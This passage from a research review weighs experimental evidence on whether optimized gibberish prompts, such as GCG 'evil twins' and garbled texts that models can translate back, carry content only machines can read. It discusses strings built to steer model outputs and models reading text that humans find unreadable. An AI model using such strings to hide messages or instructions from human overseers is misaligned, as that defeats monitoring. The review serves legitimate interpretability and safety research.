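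The test also left out the other 97% of replacements, which either changed nothing or changed more than one word. Rakotonirina and colleagues conclude that the model assembles the meaning of a string at least partly from its parts, though not by anything like the syntax of a natural language. The evidence supports this for some ordinary words, but it doesn't show that "fecture" or "Latinoamous" contributes something of its own, as a private code would require.

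### The same tests on ordinary text

Rakotonirina and colleagues ran the same tests on the original Wikipedia passages. They could shorten more than 99.5% of the passages without changing the model's continuation, and they removed 61% of the tokens on average. One passage ended "appealed to the Government for additional funding, a third". When "the Government for" was removed, the model still continued with "of which would come from the Treasury."

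The shortened passages often looked like telegrams or lists of words. As with the gibberish, the last token was nearly always essential, and the others were a mix of key tokens and fillers. The researchers take this as evidence that optimized prompts rely on the way models process all text. If so, odd-looking strings can work without a separate language, because models can also continue ordinary English that has lost most of its grammar.

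The comparison is limited because the Wikipedia passages were about four times as long as the optimized strings, and much of an article's earlier text has little bearing on the next eight tokens. After the deletions, the passages still had about 15 tokens on average, while the optimized strings had about eight. The passages were also unfinished sentences rather than requests. A request such as "Name two ways to aerate soil." has fewer words that can be deleted safely, since losing "two" or "soil" changes the request.

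### Does every token matter?

Melamed and colleagues had reached a rather different conclusion in *Prompts have evil twins*. They suspected that evil twins contained a few words that strongly affected the output and many tokens that had little or no effect. To test this, they took both evil twins and natural prompts, replaced each of the first six tokens in turn with a marker for unknown text, and measured the KL divergence between the outputs before and after.

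The replacements generally had more effect on the optimized prompts. On Pythia, Vicuna and Phi-2, replacing almost any token in an optimized prompt had some effect. Melamed and colleagues concluded that even the uncommon, non-English tokens are important. This is the token-editing result most favourable to a private code, because under the noisy-language reading, most of those tokens are filler.

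But the two procedures tested tokens differently. Rakotonirina and colleagues tried 10,000 replacements in each position and counted a token as filler even if only some of them left the continuation unchanged. The average token in their shortened strings had 303 such replacements, so an arbitrary replacement would have changed the continuation about 97% of the time. Anyone who tried just one replacement per position would have concluded that nearly every token mattered.

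The unknown marker rarely, if ever, appears in training, so a model's strong reaction may be due to the marker itself rather than the loss of the original token.

The measures differ as well. KL divergence detects any shift in the probabilities, while an exact-match test detects a change only when another token becomes the model's first choice. If a deletion lowers the probability of the top token from 0.9 to 0.6, the divergence rises but the model still picks the same token.

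This difference is probably not the main explanation, though, because Melamed and colleagues also used KL divergence in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025). They deleted each token instead of replacing it with a marker, and found that one token in each string had an outsized influence while most of the others had very little, which they described as consistent with the existence of fillers. The different result suggests that the marker largely caused the earlier finding, although some of the models and strings also differed.

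The two groups agree that natural prompts tolerate damage better. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete 61% of the tokens in natural text but only about 20% of those in optimized strings. We would expect a difference even if the optimized strings contained no private code. English is redundant, and readers could often do without words such as "to" and "the". GCG selects each token for its effect on the output and has only a few positions to fill, so its strings will tend to depend on more of their tokens, whether those tokens carry coded content or happen to work well together.

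So the non-English tokens have effects, but nobody has shown that any of them has a stable meaning. None of these experiments tested whether a token such as "bundcules" has a similar effect in other strings.

### Reordering tokens

The order of tokens in an optimized prompt matters, which suggests that the prompt is not just a bag of keywords. Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled their shortened strings and scored the new outputs with BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases two texts share, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. Shuffling all the tokens gave an average score of 0.03, and keeping the last token in place raised it only to 0.06. They had expected the tokens before the last one to be much more robust to shuffling.

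Natural text did no better. After the researchers shortened the Wikipedia passages and shuffled the remaining tokens, the scores were 0.02 when the last token was shuffled too and 0.03 when it stayed in place.

Outputs with such low scores can still be on the original subject. In one replacement test, the output changed from "skills to protect herself and others" to "skills to protect the user from harm", which had a BLEU score of only 0.15. Shuffled strings may often lead to text on roughly the right subject in different words, which BLEU would largely miss.

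Shuffling tokens also breaks up words, because many words consist of several tokens. Shuffling whole words instead would show how much of the damage comes from broken words. Rakotonirina and colleagues looked at pairs of neighbouring tokens in the strings that also occur side by side in the Pile, in either order. In 60.5% of these pairs, the order in the string was the more common one. Some strings therefore contain short pieces of normal text, which slightly favours the noisy-language reading.

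Melamed and colleagues compared each optimized prompt with its natural twin. They shuffled both repeatedly and recorded which one's outputs changed more, using KL divergence. The answer depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Start of the search | Pairs in which the natural prompt was more sensitive to order |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia (all seven sizes) | Cold | 100% |
| Phi-2 | Warm | 97% |
| Gemma-2B | Warm | 84% |
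| Gemma-2B | Cold | 63% |
| Vicuna-7B | Cold | 52% |
| Vicuna-7B | Warm | 39% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Warm | 25% |

On Pythia, every natural prompt was more sensitive than its optimized counterpart, but on Mistral the optimized prompt was more sensitive in most pairs. Melamed and colleagues report no significant difference for Vicuna, but the 95% interval for its warm-start prompts is 29% to 48%, which suggests these optimized prompts were somewhat more sensitive than the natural ones.

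Training for chat may explain part of the pattern. A base model continues a fluent sentence in fluent prose, and shuffling makes that sentence unlike normal text, whereas an optimized string already looks shuffled. Vicuna and Mistral-7B-Instruct are trained to answer requests and may still recognize one when its words are out of order. But the Gemma-2B model tested was also instruction-tuned, and its results tend in the opposite direction, so chat training cannot be the whole explanation.

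Two earlier studies found that token order matters a good deal for prompts from AutoPrompt. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts*, Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues (2023) used RoBERTa, another model that fills in blanks, to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. On one set of sentence pairs, shuffling the ten tokens of the optimized prompts reduced accuracy from 68% to 54%. Shuffling a manual prompt reduced it only from 95% to 93%.

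However, the manual prompt consisted of a question mark, a vertical bar and a comma, and the researchers had also fine-tuned the model on examples in that format. Deleting all three marks lowered the model's score by only half a percentage point. The comparison is therefore very little evidence of how word order in English compares with token order in gibberish.

In their abstract, Ishibashi and colleagues describe their optimized prompts as highly sensitive to token deletion, but in their conclusion they describe them as relatively robust to it. Their results can support either description. On the same sentence pairs, deleting one token lowered accuracy by 3 to 9 percentage points, depending on its position, and deleting seven at random lowered it by about 14.

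In the fact-finding task of the 2023 paper by Rakotonirina and colleagues, shuffling did more damage. It cut the accuracy of prompts for BERT from 50% to 11.5%, below the 27% that always giving the most common answer for each type of fact would have scored. Prompts for the other models also lost most of their accuracy.

The same paper has some evidence about why certain strings transfer between models. The researchers had BERT propose tokens and a second model, T5, choose among them. The resulting prompts averaged 29.5% accuracy across 15 models, against 26.9% for prompts from BERT alone. They also contained more real English words (86% against 82%) and kept slightly more of their accuracy after shuffling (28% against 23%).

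This suggests that the parts that transfer are mostly ordinary words, which favours the noisy-language reading. But real words alone don't make a prompt transfer well. When BERT supplied the candidate tokens and GPT-2 selected among them, 89% of the words were real, yet the prompts transferred hardly better than those from BERT alone.

Sensitivity to token order does not otherwise favour either explanation, because a code with its own grammar and a chance combination of fragments would both be sensitive to order, as ordinary English is.

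### What kinds of tokens the strings contain

For *Demystifying optimized prompts*, Melamed and colleagues trained a small model on simple children's stories, with a vocabulary of whole words. Its optimized prompts contain no word fragments, so a person can look up every token. The researchers analysed these prompts along with those they had found on the 17 open models.

The most influential token was often a punctuation mark, particularly in base models. Nouns made up the largest share of the other influential tokens. Natural prompts showed similar patterns. The influence of nouns only mildly supports the noisy-language reading. We would expect it if leftover words name the subject, but models also depend on nouns in ordinary text.

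Punctuation at the end of a string has a simpler role. For the story model, the twin of "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw" and ends "waved glanced dancers", followed by a full stop. Deleting the full stop caused a divergence of 16.2, compared with 2.8 for "Bee" and 0.7 for "dancers", the next most influential tokens. The full stop carries no information about Tom but makes a new sentence likely, so its effect comes from context and doesn't require hidden content.

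The twin also contains the word "Tom", which looks like a leftover from the original. Deleting "Tom" caused a divergence of 7.7 in the original sentence, but in the twin it had less effect than deleting "dancers". The model therefore does not necessarily rely on a recognizable word in a string, and supporters of the noisy-language reading need to test whether it does.

Optimized prompts also use rarer tokens than natural prompts. Melamed and colleagues suggest that models have learned less about rare tokens, which may give the search a stronger signal. A more basic reason is that most words in any language are rare, so a search that draws on the whole vocabulary will mostly come across rare tokens.

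For the same reason, optimized prompts use their tokens more evenly than natural ones do. Normalized entropy measures this on a scale that reaches 1 when every token occurs equally often. For Pythia-1.4B, it was 0.93 for optimized prompts and 0.80 for natural ones, and for the story model, 0.90 and 0.71. These frequencies are not evidence for a private code. An efficient code would use its tokens evenly to avoid wasting capacity, but tokens picked at random from the vocabulary would also be evenly distributed.

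Cherepanova and Zou also studied token order by estimating how uncertain each token is given the one before it. On Llama 2 7B, the value was 13.35 for random strings, 13.08 for optimized strings and 12.06 for natural prompts. The optimized strings are therefore more regular than random ones, but only by about a fifth of the difference between random strings and natural prompts. Some of this regularity may come from words that recur across strings with the same kind of target, such as "wiki" or, for headlines, "news" and "title".

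## Experiments that test whether a model can use the content

Deleting and replacing tokens can show which parts of a string affect one output, but not whether the model can do anything else with the string. If a string produces "The stock price of GoldMine Inc. increased by 20% last week" only through a lucky combination of tokens, it should give the model little help in answering whether the shareholders gained.

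In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) searched for garbled strings that models could translate back into plain English, then had models answer questions using the same strings. The questions played no part in the search, so the search alone cannot explain correct answers, which makes this the clearest behavioural test so far of whether gibberish can have content that a model can use.

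### Searching for text that models can translate back

For an original text *S*, Duan and colleagues looked for the string *x* that maximizes

$$\sum_{M}\sum_{t}\log P_M(S \mid x, t)$$

Here *M* stands for each of two search models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-7B, and *t* for each instruction to restore the text, such as a request to translate it into natural language. A good string makes both models likely to write out the original word for word. The search is a variant of GCG that uses two models and starts with the words of the original in shuffled order, with exclamation marks inserted at random. In each round, the search uses both models to generate single-token swaps. It then converts the altered strings back into plain characters, because the two models split text into tokens differently, and keeps the string with the best combined score.

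This search starts with every word of the original and rewards strings from which a model can recover those words, whereas the search for evil twins used only sampled answers. The results of this search can therefore show that gibberish can carry usable content, but not that evil twins do.

One of the original prompts comes from a maths problem, "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms." The garbled version begins "Each and : algebra dinner! absolutely 7 do): shortly . seastar collected the". It continues with scraps of code, a German-looking word, and "one", "5", "14", "starfish with", "Carly" and "arms". Every distinct word of the original is still there, but in a different order. The original describes 7 × 5 + 14 = 49 arms. In the garbled version, the numbers appear as 7, one, 5, 14, and the number next to "starfish" is 14.

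Duan and colleagues checked the strings by having them translated back. The translations matched the original exactly for 56% of short statements about invented companies and people, and for 66% of the maths texts. A program that tests whether one text follows from another passed 86% of the translated statements and 65% of the translated maths texts. About a third of the maths strings therefore failed at the task they were optimized for, so some later failures may be due to the search rather than to the models that read the strings.

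### Answering questions from garbled text

Duan and colleagues used two sets of questions. For the first, GPT-3.5 wrote statements about things that do not exist, so that models could not answer from memory. One statement is "EcoGardens launched a new sustainable packaging initiative", and the questions ask which company launched the initiative and what EcoGardens launched. An answer counted as correct if it contained the right keywords. The second set consists of 100 fairly easy school maths problems from GSM8K, a widely used collection, and their answers do not appear in the text. The researchers garbled the context but left the question in plain English.

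The researchers compared the garbled strings with the originals and with the starting point of the search, in which the original words are shuffled and mixed with special characters:

| Questions | Models | Original | Shuffled with noise | Optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented entities | Two search models | 93% | 48% | 90% |
| Invented entities | Five other models | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Arithmetic | Two search models | 74% | 16% | 31% |
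| Arithmetic | Five other models | 88% | 27% | 54% |

The five other models were Llama 3 8B and 70B, Gemma 2 9B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. With optimized strings, they kept about 82% of their normal accuracy on invented entities and 62% on arithmetic. (NUS Computing's *How AI Models Learn to Read* (2025), an article from the university where several of the researchers work, mistakenly gives the second figure as the accuracy itself.)

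On arithmetic, the search models scored lower than the others and also kept a smaller share of their accuracy on the original text, only 42%. Llama 3 70B, which played no part in the search, solved 75% of the garbled problems. Like the evil twins that worked slightly better on Gemini Pro than on Vicuna, these results fit damaged English better than a code private to the search models. However, the search models had an advantage on invented entities, so the strings are also somewhat tuned to those models.

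Being able to restore a text also seems to differ from being able to use it. If the search models did the translating, they could have solved about half of the garbled problems by restating each one before answering it (0.66 × 0.74 ≈ 0.49), but they solved 31% when they answered directly.

Base models also solved some of the garbled problems. After eight solved examples in plain English, the base version of Mistral-7B solved 38% of them and the base version of Llama 3 8B solved 42%, compared with 71% and 87% of the original problems. Using garbled text therefore does not require training to follow instructions. But Duan and colleagues do not report how the base models did on shuffled text, so it is unclear how much of this success is due to the search.

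### What the search adds to a pile of keywords

The shuffled text matters as a baseline because it contains all the original words. When EcoGardens is the only company in the text, a model can name the company that launched an initiative however scrambled the rest is. The 80% on invented entities should therefore be compared with the shuffled text's 54%, and the 54% on arithmetic with its 27%. The search closes about 60% of the gap between shuffled and original text for invented entities, and 44% for arithmetic.

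This gain is evidence against the simplest version of the conditioning reading, in which a string only makes a topic more likely. Shuffled words about Carly's starfish suggest the topic just as well but lead to far fewer correct answers.

Several things other than a private code could explain the gain. The search may bring words closer to their original order, repeat important ones, or add translations. The garbled statement about EcoGardens has the name, "launched" and "initiative" in the right order, along with "nouvelles" (French for "new") and "packstoff" (German for "packaging material"). It also contains "sentence", "grammar level" and "Parse", which are unrelated to EcoGardens but may make a model more likely to treat the string as a damaged sentence to repair.

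A model can also fill gaps with the most likely words. The garbled sentence about GoldMine still contains "stock", "price", "20%" and "week", but not "increased" or any recognizable substitute. A model could restore "increased" simply because stock prices in such sentences often increase. Replacing "increased" with "decreased" before garbling the sentence would show whether the string conveys the direction of the change.

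The scores for shuffled text also seem oddly low. GPT-4o answered only 61% of the questions about short shuffled statements, although its predecessor, GPT-4, could cope with what looks like worse damage. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) scrambled all the letters within each word of recent news texts. When they asked GPT-4 to restore the sentences, it removed 95% of the damage. When it answered questions from the scrambled text, it kept 88% of the benefit it got from the readable version. No search had adapted the text to GPT-4, so a capable model can repair noise without one. However, the words stayed in their original order.

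Restoring order seems harder. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) reports that 12 models put scrambled items of four units back in the exact order in 21% of cases, or 31% when they reasoned step by step. A search that partly restores the order of the words could therefore help a lot.

Models may score poorly partly because they don't go along with the task. In another version of the experiment, Duan and colleagues gave the context in one message, inserted the reply "OK, got it." and then asked the question. Llama 3 8B's score on invented entities rose from 29% to 51% for shuffled text and from 63% to 84% for optimized text. The advantage of optimized over shuffled text persisted, but its size depended on the format of the conversation. Averaged over the models not used in the search, it stayed at 26 percentage points for invented entities but fell from 27 to 18 for arithmetic.

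Duan and colleagues also compared the optimized strings with original problems from which they had deleted the least influential tokens, sometimes adding random ones. When they kept 70% of the tokens, Llama 3 70B solved at most 28% of the problems, compared with 75% for optimized strings. But the deletions could remove essential information. The shortened text about Carly no longer includes the number 14, so nobody could work out the total from it. The optimized string contains all the numbers, which is enough to explain why the model did better with it.

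### When the original words are excluded

Duan and colleagues acknowledge that their strings inevitably contain words from the original. They also tried starting the search from a string with none of the original tokens and barring it from adding any. They report that performance was much worse, but give no figures.

This is probably the closest anyone has come to comparing the two versions of the message reading. If models had a rich vocabulary of their own, the search should have been able to find another way to express "starfish". The result favours the noisy-language reading, though not decisively, because GCG may have failed to find strings that exist. Improving a shuffled sentence one token at a time is much easier than building its content from nothing. A "much worse" score could also still be well above that of a model given no context. Even a success would have needed checking, since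 a ban on "new" does not exclude "nouvelles".

The researchers also found that a model's understanding of garbled text depends on the question. When they measured internal activity, the model's representation of the garbled text moved closer to that of the original as the model processed the words of the question. NUS Computing compares the question to scaffolding. If the string contains "twice", "Brandon", "sold" and "geckos", a question about how many geckos Brandon sold the year before supplies most of the missing relations between those words.

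A model that relies on the question in this way is still using information from the string, but it may not have recovered a complete statement. Questions that don't hint at the answer could test whether it has. One example is "How many arms does the seastar have?", where the answer could be 5, 7 or 14. The model might still guess correctly from world knowledge, because most seastars have five arms, so an invented animal would be better.

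It is also unclear how unreadable these strings are to people. Duan and colleagues did not have people answer the questions, and a patient reader would probably find "EcoGardens" in the gibberish. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested human readers on a dense shorthand that models had written. The students' accuracy fell, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy stayed high.

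### Training on garbled instructions

Duan and colleagues then tested whether models can learn from garbled text. They used LIMA, a set of about 1,000 instructions with carefully written answers. They first used GPT-4 to shorten the instructions, because many were too long for the search. They then trained three base models on the original answers, each paired with the shortened instruction, a garbled version of it, random tokens, or nothing.

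They compared the resulting models on AlpacaEval, a test in which another model judges which of two answers is better. The models trained on garbled instructions were about even overall with the same models trained on readable ones, winning 49.8% of comparisons for Llama 3 8B, 47.1% for Gemma 2 9B and 52.2% for Llama 3 70B. The average is 49.71% in the abstract, which matches these three figures, but 48.82% in the results section.

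But the models may not have needed to learn much from the instructions. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B and OLMo-7B on the LIMA answers without the instructions. These models won about 43% of comparisons with models tuned on instructions and answers, while the base models won less than 5%. Given an instruction, the base Llama 2 assigned the matching answer a higher probability than the answer to another random instruction 80% of the time. It had already learned which answers belong to which instructions, and the training mainly made it more likely to write an answer. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) also reports that training on answers alone produces models that follow instructions.

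A win rate near 50% for garbled instructions is therefore less impressive than it sounds, since no instructions at all can yield 43%, at least on those two models. Duan and colleagues report that their own random and empty controls did much worse than the garbled instructions on AlpacaEval. Their results on MixEval, which combines questions from many existing tests, are more mixed:

| Model | Type of question | Readable | Garbled | Random | Empty |
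|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Multiple choice | 54.5% | 55.2% | 56.3% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | Free answer | 58.3% | 55.4% | 44.5% | 46.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Multiple choice | 60.7% | 62.3% | 58.5% | 58.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Free answer | 61.6% | 60.3% | 48.1% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | Multiple choice | 72.1% | 70.7% | 63.5% | 61.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | Free answer | 80.9% | 79.9% | 63.1% | 66.2% |

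On multiple-choice questions, Llama 3 8B did best after training with no instructions, and it did better with random tokens than with readable instructions, so those scores cannot be evidence that it learned anything from garbled text. For Gemma 2 9B, training with no instructions came within about a percentage point of training with garbled instructions on free-form answers. The clearest evidence comes from Llama 3 70B, where garbled instructions beat both no instructions and random tokens by at least 7 points on multiple choice and 13 on free-form answers.

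Random tokens may harm a model by teaching it that the user's text is unrelated to the answer. Garbled instructions are still related to the answer because they contain words such as "recipe" or "Python". The study's training experiments did not include a control with shuffled instructions, which would have shown whether the search adds anything beyond these words.

An earlier study, *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (2023), gives a reason to expect shuffled instructions to do well. It found that models trained with simplified task definitions did almost as well as models trained with complete ones. Misleading examples also worked nearly as well as correct ones when there were at most 50 training items per task. If models can do well after training with so much information missing or wrong, their success after training on gibberish is weak evidence that they understood it.

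The experiment with garbled arithmetic is more informative because its test questions were garbled too. Duan and colleagues garbled 1,333 GSM8K training problems and paired each with several worked solutions, which gave 14,886 examples. They trained four models and tested them on 654 other garbled problems. The models averaged 31.8% after training on garbled problems, compared with 20.6% for readable problems, 14.5% for empty ones and 11.9% for random tokens.

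The garbled strings must therefore share features that a model can learn and apply to new strings. Duan and colleagues call these generalizable unnatural patterns. The strings could share a vocabulary, or the model may have learned to skip code fragments and reassemble the remaining words. Training on shuffled problems with random noise would help distinguish these explanations. If it produced the same gain, practice with messy text would be enough to explain the result.

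### Asking a model what the string means

Having a model translate a string back into English is a weak test of understanding if the search optimized the string for that task. Having the model put an evil twin into plain words would be more revealing, because the search found the twin only through its effect on outputs. No one seems to have published a systematic test of this kind.

Cherepanova and Zou found a similar case by accident while searching for a string that would make Llama 2 7B write a note to someone called Shmuel about the abstract for an October presentation. The search failed, and the model instead described the string as a "cryptic message" and offered an interpretation. This shows that models can treat gibberish as something to decode without being asked to. But the string contains "abstract" and "October", so the model could have produced a plausible interpretation without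 any hidden content.

Misspelled instructions can produce the same behaviour. In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025), models often still translated a text when the instruction was garbled into nonsense such as "Reaajaky fgo trormm". Some first tried to correct the instruction or treated it as a cipher. However, the names of the two languages remained intact, and a text labelled with one language and followed by the name of another already suggests a translation.

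In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can explain an invented word. They added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, and adjusted only the vector that represents the word until "Give me a ___ answer" produced, for example, very short or flattering answers. They then asked Gemma what the word meant. To check the explanation, they put it in place of the word and measured whether it had the same effect. They call this plug-in evaluation.

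Across seven such words, the new word produced on average 92% of the intended change in behaviour. Longer descriptions that another model compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire produced 83%, and the best single-word synonym produced 39%. So a model can sometimes describe an expression it has never encountered in human text, without any training on descriptions of it.

Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for a word that produced single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" shortened Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The effect transferred to Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median response fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such expressions machine-only synonyms, and this is one of the best examples of a word that affects models in a way people would not expect. But "lack" is an English word associated with absence, and Gemma and Gemini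 both come from Google, so a code unrelated to human language is not needed to explain the result.

Models' explanations of a word can also reflect how the researchers made it. The vector for the short-answer word started as a copy of the vector for "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for the word were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The word that made Gemma overuse "like" started as a copy of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". None of these produced more than 5% of the intended change, while the longer description of the word produced 32%. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues suspect that the model compiling that description may have noticed how often Gemma used "like" in its answers. If so, the description came from Gemma's behaviour and not from its account of the word.

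Research on soft prompts has run into the same difficulty. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) notes that the ordinary tokens closest to a soft prompt's vectors are often misleading about its task, and proposes a dedicated translator model. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (2024) obtains descriptions by transferring the model's internal states into a second run. Asking the model directly does not seem to work well. According to *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), a model asked to describe learned soft tokens usually names the ordinary token their training started from, a space.

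The same study then tried an indirect method on a model that finds objects in images. The model described the objects while the soft prompt was active, and a summary of its descriptions became a new prompt in plain English. This prompt scored 12.5 on a detection benchmark, not far below the 14.7 of the best soft prompts. But the same procedure without a soft prompt scored 12.2, so nearly all of the success came from the procedure itself.

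A test of evil twins would need a similar control. Researchers could ask a model to restate each twin, run the restatement as a prompt, and measure how closely the resulting outputs match those of the original request. They could then repeat this with only the twin's intact English words. If the full twin led to clearly better restatements, particularly of details such as numbers and negations, the model would be recovering content that those words alone do not supply.

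## Measurements of the model's internal activity

The experiments described so far compare a model's inputs with its outputs. Researchers can also record the model's internal activity while it processes a string. If a gibberish prompt and its natural counterpart produce the same internal states, the model processes them as the same request. If only the final predictions match, the gibberish more likely shifts the probabilities through a different process, without any shared content.

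Similar internal states are stronger evidence that two prompts share content than different states are evidence that they don't. A model's states also reflect wording, which is why an arrow and a colon that served the same function produced different states in every layer in the tests mentioned earlier. To suggest that gibberish and English prompts differ in content, their states would have to differ by more than those of two English paraphrases do.

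### Activations and how researchers read them

A language model converts each token into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, and a feed-forward network then processes each vector separately. Researchers call the numbers these layers produce activations. The model computes the probabilities of the next token from the last layer's vector for the last token.

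A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict a property of the text, such as whether it is in English or French. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that property, though the model may not use that information.

Another method reads a middle layer through the output vocabulary. A model normally converts only its final vector into next-token probabilities, but researchers can apply the same conversion to the vector *h* after any layer ℓ:

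$$P^{(\ell)} = \text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(h^{(\ell)})\big)$$

Here "norm" rescales the vector, *W* turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. Early layers may store information in a format that this conversion decodes poorly, so the results for those layers are less reliable.

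### Different units for the same task

*Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) studied two small base models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, as they completed facts. One task was to name the continent a place belongs to. In an English prompt, the name of the place was followed by "belongs to the continent of". In a prompt from AutoPrompt, it was followed by "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough", which worked better. The study also included soft prompts made of five vectors.

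For each prompt, the researchers recorded which feed-forward units were active, counting a unit as active if its value was above zero for more than a fifth of the names they tried. They measured the overlap between two prompts for the same task by dividing the number of units active under both by the number active under either. Prompts of the same kind overlapped by 33% to 66% on average, depending on the kind and the model, while prompts of different kinds overlapped by 13% to 26%.

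This measure makes the gap look a little larger than it is. If two prompts activate the same number of units, they share a third of their active units when the overlap is 20% and two thirds when it is 50%.

Among English prompts on OPT-1.3b, pairs that activated more of the same units also gave the same answers more often, with a correlation of 0.60. The correlation was 0.61 among AutoPrompt strings. For pairs of one English prompt and one AutoPrompt string, it was only 0.13, and it was close to zero on the smaller model. Gibberish and English prompts can evidently lead to the same answer without activating the same units.

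These results favour the conditioning reading, but the prompts were not evil twins, which are strings chosen to match an English prompt's outputs. AutoPrompt searched for strings that produce correct answers. On OPT-1.3b, its strings were right 46% of the time and the English prompts 29% of the time, so some of the internal difference may reflect differences in the answers.

The study also does not compare overlap between tasks. If a gibberish prompt about continents shared more units with English prompts about continents than with English prompts about capital cities, that would suggest some shared content, even if the overall overlap were low.

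Kervadec and colleagues then looked for units that were typical of one kind of prompt and strongly influenced the output. They ran Wikipedia text through the models to see which tokens activated these units most. In OPT-350m, units typical of English prompts responded to words such as "why", "does" and "noticed". Units typical of AutoPrompt strings responded to many programming terms, such as "iterator" and "json". The researchers suggest that only natural prompts use a genuinely linguistic circuit.

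This conclusion rests on little evidence, because only four units in each model were typical of AutoPrompt strings. Looser criteria that admitted more units gave similar results, but the selection method favours this finding because it picks out units that English prompts rarely activate. In OPT-1.3b, the larger model, the AutoPrompt units responded to more ordinary words, and the overlap between kinds of prompt tended to be higher. Larger models may therefore process AutoPrompt strings and English prompts more similarly, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

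The researchers do not know how units that respond to code fragments help a model name a continent. They conjecture that many such units together push the network towards the right subject, along pathways that arose by chance during training. This is close to the view that gibberish prompts act as context that shifts the model's predictions. The researchers doubt that each string exploits a separate accident of training, because some of the same units are active across many tasks.

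Training is necessary for the effect. When the researchers ran AutoPrompt on untrained copies of OPT-1.3b, nearly all the resulting strings had 0% accuracy. Soft prompts could at best make the untrained models give a task's most common answer, so they achieved much less than the soft prefixes that steered untrained coin-flip predictors.

### What a probe can detect

Several groups have detected gibberish prompts from a model's activations. Kervadec and colleagues trained probes on prompts for some tasks and tested them on prompts for others. The probes distinguished English prompts from AutoPrompt strings at every layer, using less than 1% of the units on average.

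In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed and colleagues did something similar with evil twins on 17 open models of up to 3 billion parameters. They ranked each feature (one number in the activation vector at a prompt's last token) by how much its average differed between natural and optimized prompts. Probes that used only the top few features distinguished the two kinds of prompt with high accuracy.

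Neither result shows that the content differs. Kervadec and colleagues tested their probes on new tasks, so the probes must have detected something common to gibberish across tasks, which could simply be its oddness. A model could extract the full meaning of a badly misspelled letter and still have activations that mark the letter as misspelled.

A probe that reads activations at the last token could also succeed by identifying that token, without any information about the rest of the prompt. In one of the pairs that Melamed and colleagues show, the natural prompt ends in a full stop, while its twin ends in a single token that combines a question mark, a bracket and a full stop.

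One control seems to be evidence against the idea that the probes detect only oddness. Melamed and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish natural prompts from "randomly generated prompts", and those probes did little better than guessing. If random prompts are as odd as optimized ones, probes that detect oddness should have worked on both.

But this control seems to conflict with a result from Cherepanova and Zou. They used UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data as a flat map, to plot the last layer's vector at each prompt's last token. On Llama 2 7B, natural prompts, successful optimized prompts and strings of random tokens formed three separate clusters. If random strings and natural prompts are separate on this map, a probe should be able to tell them apart too. The two studies used different models, and Melamed and colleagues don't describe how they generated their random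 prompts, so the disagreement remains unexplained.

All the natural prompts began with "Repeat this sentence:", so they would probably have formed a cluster on the map whatever the model did with gibberish. UMAP also distorts distances, so the gaps between clusters may not mean much. On Vicuna, the optimized prompts lay between the natural and the random ones. This could mean that Vicuna treats them as partly meaningful, but the map can't establish that.

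Cherepanova and Zou also added strings from AutoPrompt, which succeeded for only 15% of Wikipedia targets on Llama 2 7B. These strings fell in the same cluster as those from GCG, so the cluster is not unique to GCG, although the two methods are closely related.

### Removing the distinguishing features

If a model processed gibberish through a special mechanism, disabling that mechanism should disrupt its predictions more for gibberish prompts than for English ones. Melamed and colleagues tested this by setting to zero the features that best separated the two kinds of prompt, one layer at a time, and checking the effect on the model's ten most probable next tokens. They expected a larger effect for the optimized gibberish prompts, because these are also more sensitive to changes in their tokens.

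In most layers, removing these features harmed the output about equally for gibberish and English prompts. It did more harm than removing random features, so these features do matter to the output. The similar effect on both kinds of prompt counts against a separate pathway for gibberish and fits poorly with the distinct units that Kervadec and colleagues found. In some models, the first and last layers were more sensitive than the rest.

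However, the method of choosing features may explain the result. It ranks them by the raw difference between averages, which favours features with generally large values. Setting such a feature to zero could disrupt a model whatever text it is processing. The comparison with random features does not rule this out, because most random features will have smaller values. A better test would be to replace each feature with its average value, or to remove equally large features that do not separate the prompts.

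### Comparing the prompts layer by layer

The most direct test compares a natural prompt with its gibberish twin layer by layer. After each layer, Melamed and colleagues converted each prompt's last-token vector into probabilities over the output vocabulary, then calculated the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities.

In instruction-tuned models, the internal activity for the two prompts started out similar, diverged in the middle layers and converged sharply in the last few. In base models, it tended to differ more, starting in the early layers, but also converged near the end. Melamed and colleagues conclude that the later layers are mainly responsible for making the prompts functionally similar.

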